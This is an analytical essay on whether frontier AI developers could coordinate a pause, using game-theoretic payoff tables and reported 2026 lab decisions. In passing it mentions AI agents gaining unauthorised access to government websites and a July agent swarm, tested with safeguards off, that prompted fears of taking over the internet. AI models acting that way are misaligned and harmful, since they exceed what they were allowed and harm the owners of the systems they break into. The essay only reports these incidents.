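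Nobody knows where the dangerous level of capability lies. Diario TI notes that Amodei wants a qualified agency to set capability thresholds but proposes no values for them. If the range of possible thresholds is wide enough, the game can become a prisoner's dilemma again, as with the polluted lake.

Developers could agree on their own line. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early proposal, would have them pause when tests reveal dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought labs should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Like an agreed line at the lake, this trigger would make clear when to stop but wouldn't by itself remove the incentive to go slightly past it.

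### Can outsiders fill the gap?

According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei estimates that leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. In September he wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. American firms probably couldn't gain that much time by holding back alone.

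Suppose Chinese developers keep advancing at the leaders' normal pace. If the American firms stop, the Chinese firms reach today's frontier in six to twelve months. If the American firms continue at half speed, the Chinese firms take twice as long to catch up, but the frontier keeps moving in the meantime. Either way, frontier progress is delayed by six to twelve months, which is the length of the American lead.

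Amodei also wants export controls on AI chips and limits on China's remote access to data centres. If these held Chinese developers to 70% of the leaders' normal speed, a full stop would gain about 9 to 17 months before they caught up. Going at half speed would gain 15 to 30 months, because the leaders would keep their lead for longer. (These figures assume that progress doesn't accelerate and that the lead in months is a fair measure of the distance.)

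Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, cause a further problem. Even if a developer promises not to release the next one, it can't take back the copies people already have.

If outsiders could fill the gap at once, a pause would set its members back without protecting anyone, so they would prefer to race. The obvious remedy is to include the outsiders, but neither the US nor the Chinese government sounded eager in September. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes President Trump's reply that "whoever wins AI wins", while China's *Global Times* described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

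Later that month, however, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants the two governments to use their AI dialogue to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them. The hotline doesn't limit anyone's training, so for now the premise holds for several months at most.

### Is a joint pause worth its cost?

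The developers say publicly that they place a high value on keeping AI under control. OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* collects the replies to his September essay. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct.

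None of this shows how much any of them would give up for a pause. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Karpf argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that new technologies develop where the money is and that the industry shouldn't police itself. Anthropic's new shareholders may give it another reason to keep going.

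Amodei's objections to a pause include the benefits of AI and the risk that authoritarian states would build it first. The second objection disappears if those states pause too. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi therefore asks him whether he would want an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. His answer would show whether Anthropic would want to stop completely if everyone else did. If the pause needs every company, it fails when even one doesn't want it.

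How much a developer loses by pausing also depends on who else pauses. Amodei expects a coordinated slowdown to give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", whereas a company that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals. In the lake game, by contrast, a farm gives up the same profit whatever its neighbours do.

According to The Indian Express, David Sacks, an investor and frequent critic of Amodei, told the companies that if they want to avoid superintelligence, they can simply agree among themselves not to build it. Such an agreement could work if the companies are in a stag hunt, but not if they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

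Even an agreement to pause may need an antitrust exemption. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are legally challenging, and he has asked for exemptions. Altman doesn't think the companies need to wait for one before they start coordinating. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for exemptions a ruse. If lawyers kept the companies from discussing who would hold back and for how long, the companies would lose the simplest way to build trust.

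### Can developers see who is holding back?

Frontier AI developers mostly can't tell whether other labs are holding back. OpenAI admits that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and on 1 December Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* said it was unclear whether the pause was still in effect.

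It can also be hard to say what counts as a pause. Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model gains its basic abilities, for its next flagship model. But UA.News reports that the company is still doing smaller-scale research, which will make up some of the lost time. A developer can partly break a pause, like the farm that secretly spreads three bags of fertiliser instead of two.

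Amodei's main remedy is embedded evaluators, outside experts who get roughly the same access as employees. He calls them the key step for making any promise verifiable. Anthropic committed to the idea in September, and OpenAI followed the same day. Amodei says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence then advocated similar steps for the whole industry. But according to thezvi, the companies are giving evaluators less than full access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

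OpenAI also plans to publish its progress in *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to Webtekno, OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that the figures would be hard for labs to compare and that they miss some kinds of progress. Outsiders can't check the figures because they come from OpenAI's private code.

As long as developers can't see each other's choices, none can wait for the others to commit first, so a pause depends on what each expects the others to do. A developer that could race undetected for a long time might gain by breaking its promise, even if the others would eventually respond. Effective evaluators would help with both problems, but only at companies that give them access.

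### Does the required number stay the same?

A developer far behind the frontier adds little danger by continuing to work, so at first only the leaders have to stop. Alberto counts two leaders, Anthropic and OpenAI. But Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, and says the last one ranks first on an index of coding agents. A pause by Anthropic and OpenAI might therefore need Google to join immediately, other developers within months and Chinese developers within a year.

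Suppose a developer will pause only if it sees at least a 40% chance that all the others will too, and it thinks each is independently 80% likely to. The chance that all the others pause is 80% with one other developer, 51% with three, and 21% with seven. Trust that is high enough to start a pause among a few developers is therefore too low to sustain it once more have to join. A leading developer that foresees this may decide not to start.

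Legislation could keep small the number of developers that would need to join a pause voluntarily. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes Amodei's argument that regulation of all American frontier companies would cover "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". Such regulation wouldn't cover companies in other countries.

### What the one-company pauses show

In a threshold game where success takes more than one player, a developer that expects to pause alone loses by pausing. OpenAI and Anthropic have nevertheless each held back on their own.

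| Start | Developer | What it held back | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Training of GPT-6 Astra, for a little over two weeks | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's possible hacking abilities |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Safety and security work |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next flagship, for at least six weeks | Better security and alignment |
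| November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Better detection of misuse |
| November | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model in research on later ones, for 14 days | A first step towards a speed limit |

OpenAI seems to have had self-interested reasons to hold back. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* links the August measures to the attack and to early evidence about Astra. Webtekno notes that the September pause came right after more security failures, including unauthorised access to government websites. A company whose agents break into other people's systems risks lawsuits, new restrictions and angry customers. It may therefore do best to pause even if every rival races, so its choice doesn't depend on enough others pausing to reach a threshold.

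A shortage of computing power may have made restraint easier. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI stopped accepting new customers for its $200 plan in September to preserve capacity. A company that is short of capacity can use some of the computers it isn't using for training to serve customers. Siddiqui also reports that Altman had talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs, so OpenAI may not have been acting only out of self-interest.

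Anthropic's delay is harder to interpret, because Amodei says no incident caused it. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices put pressure on the others. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. If this works, restraint benefits each rival by helping it attract staff and customers, whereas in a threshold game restraint benefits a developer because its own choice decides the outcome.

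Amodei will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with Anthropic's own progress by January, and nothing in the plan depends on what rivals do. A developer trying to organize a joint pause would more naturally promise to keep pausing as long as enough others joined. So far no company has made such an offer. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes OpenAI's wish for common standards that would protect cautious developers from falling behind, but OpenAI named no date and no required number of companies.

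Rivals have more readily copied the steps that require less sacrifice. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise about evaluators within a day, but it responded to the six-week delay with a statement of principles. Google's new models are weak evidence that it refused to join the delay, since it released them before Amodei announced it.

Critics think Anthropic has commercial motives for supporting restraint. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that Anthropic imposes rules on itself so that governments will impose them on its competitors. An article from Fudan University, *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), notes that Anthropic had earlier called for a slowdown within days of a reported filing to go public. Commercial motives wouldn't make the danger less real, even if they explain part of the company's behaviour, but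 they do suggest that the restraint would end once it stopped being good for business.

Some restraint was involuntary. Fortune reports that export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and that US officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The government can evidently hold a company back regardless of what the company expects its rivals to do.

### A worked case

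Every number in this example is an assumption. A successful pause is worth 1 to each developer in the group. Pausing lowers a developer's payoff by 0.1 if everyone else in the group pauses too, and by 0.4 if anyone in the group races and takes some of its business. The chance that outsiders don't undo the pause is *h*.

If every member of the group must pause, a developer that pauses can expect *h* − 0.1 when all the others do and −0.4 when they don't. A developer that races gets nothing, because the pause then fails. With *P* for the chance that all the others pause, holding back is worthwhile if

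P ≥ 0.4 / (h − 0.1 + 0.4)

With four developers and an *h* of 0.7, *P* must be at least 0.4. If the other three decide independently, each must be at least 74% likely to pause. The next table compares several groups. In the rows where one developer may race, the developers that pause bear the higher cost of 0.4 even if they succeed.

| Group | Number that must pause | *h* | Confidence each needs in each other member | Gain for each if all pause |
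|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two leading US firms | 2 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.2 |
| Four US firms | 3 | 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| Four US firms | 4 | 0.7 | 0.74 | 0.6 |
| Eight developers, including Chinese and open-weight ones | 7 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.9 |
| Eight developers, including Chinese and open-weight ones | 8 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.9 |

A pause by two firms needs relatively little trust but brings little benefit, since other American labs are close behind. The eight-member pause brings the most benefit, but it also needs the most trust unless outsiders are likely to undo a pause by the four American firms. When everyone in the group must pause, the four need less confidence in each other than the eight do, as long as *h* for the American pause is above about 0.36. If *h* is lower, the eight need less confidence in each other than the four do.

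Letting one firm race lowers the tipping belief, but it also gives every firm a reason to hope it will be that firm. OpenAI's founding charter contains a possible way to choose the firm. In it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI before it did (*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025). If every developer kept such a promise, the leader would be the one allowed to race.

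However, each of the other three would gain only 0.3 from a successful pause instead of 0.6, and would have to be 76% confident that each of the other two would hold back. They would also have to agree that the leader was careful enough to deserve their help.

The next table starts from the case where all four American firms must pause and changes one assumption at a time. The last two columns show how confident each developer needs to be in each of the others.

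| Assumption | Favourable value | Unfavourable value | Confidence, favourable | Confidence, unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers in the group, all of which must pause | 2 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| Chance that outsiders don't undo the pause | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.69 | No level is enough |
| Cost if all pause | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Cost if a rival races | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Value of a successful pause | 10 | 0.1 | 0.38 | No level is enough |

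Whether a developer should pause depends most on how much it values success. A developer that values success at 10 should pause even if it doubts each of its rivals, while one that values it below about 0.14 shouldn't pause even if it trusts them completely. The table covers a wide range of values because people disagree so much about the danger. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and the rest saw a smaller one.

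The chance that outsiders undo the pause matters almost as much. The direct cost of a joint pause makes little difference within the range shown, so developers that only promise to share that cost would leave the two biggest obstacles in place.

### The case against a pause

The most serious objection is that the harm from failed restraint could go far beyond lost business. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, which warned that a lone American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It noted that the head of Alibaba had announced a plan for superintelligence, with investments of more than $53 billion, shortly after a public call to prohibit it.

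This resembles the disarmament case, in which the one state that keeps its weapons can subjugate the others. If a firm lost 2 instead of 0.4 by holding back while a rival raced, each of the four American firms would need to be 92% confident that each of the others would hold back. This still understates the problem, because in the example members lose nothing extra when outsiders undo their pause. The objection is much weaker against a pause that includes China, or a short one that preserves some of the lead.

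A successful pause would also harm people who aren't developers. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, patients would die because of a year's delay, and the companies' payoffs don't include those deaths.

An agreement among companies to hold back does not always benefit the public. In a cartel, for example, each firm sells less so that all of them can charge more. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, called Amodei's proposal "a cartel by any other name". The American Conservative adds that onerous rules would stifle new companies. That objection is stronger against standards that the leading firms write for themselves than against Amodei's proposed law, which would apply only to frontier companies. But a small company would still face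 the burden if it caught up, and somebody would have to supervise the regulator.

Some critics doubt the danger itself. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents like the one in July could take over the entire internet. Il Foglio points out that the July test had safeguards switched off, and that Amodei's essay doesn't explain how he arrived at the forecast. In the worked case, a developer with such doubts places a lower value on success, and if its doubts are strong enough, it has no reason to pause.

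### Restraint below the threshold

The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He argues that the driver needs to stop, not just slow down. That is right if even a slow car would reach the edge before the fog lifts, but slowing down helps if researchers can use the extra time to find the edge.

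Suppose, as another invented example, that they need between 0 and 24 months more than they would otherwise have, with every number in that range equally likely. Delaying the frontier by six weeks then reduces the chance that they are too late by about 6 percentage points. But a delay at one company may not delay the frontier at all. If a rival is level with Anthropic, it will reach the next stage just as early even if Anthropic delays.

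A company that holds back alone can still make a later joint pause easier. According to UA.News, Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and now trains sensitive models on isolated computers to make them harder to steal. An outsider that stole a leading model could close the gap at once. In the worked case, if better security raised *h* from 0.7 to 0.9, the confidence each of the four firms needs would fall from 74% to 69%.

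Anthropic's 14-day wait is a smaller step. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow. Häggström supposes that runaway self-improvement would take six more generations of models to reach the dangerous level. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add 12 weeks. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which would add 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two he hopes for. To gain that much time, every developer near the frontier would have to wait, and each wait would have to delay the new generation by its full length.
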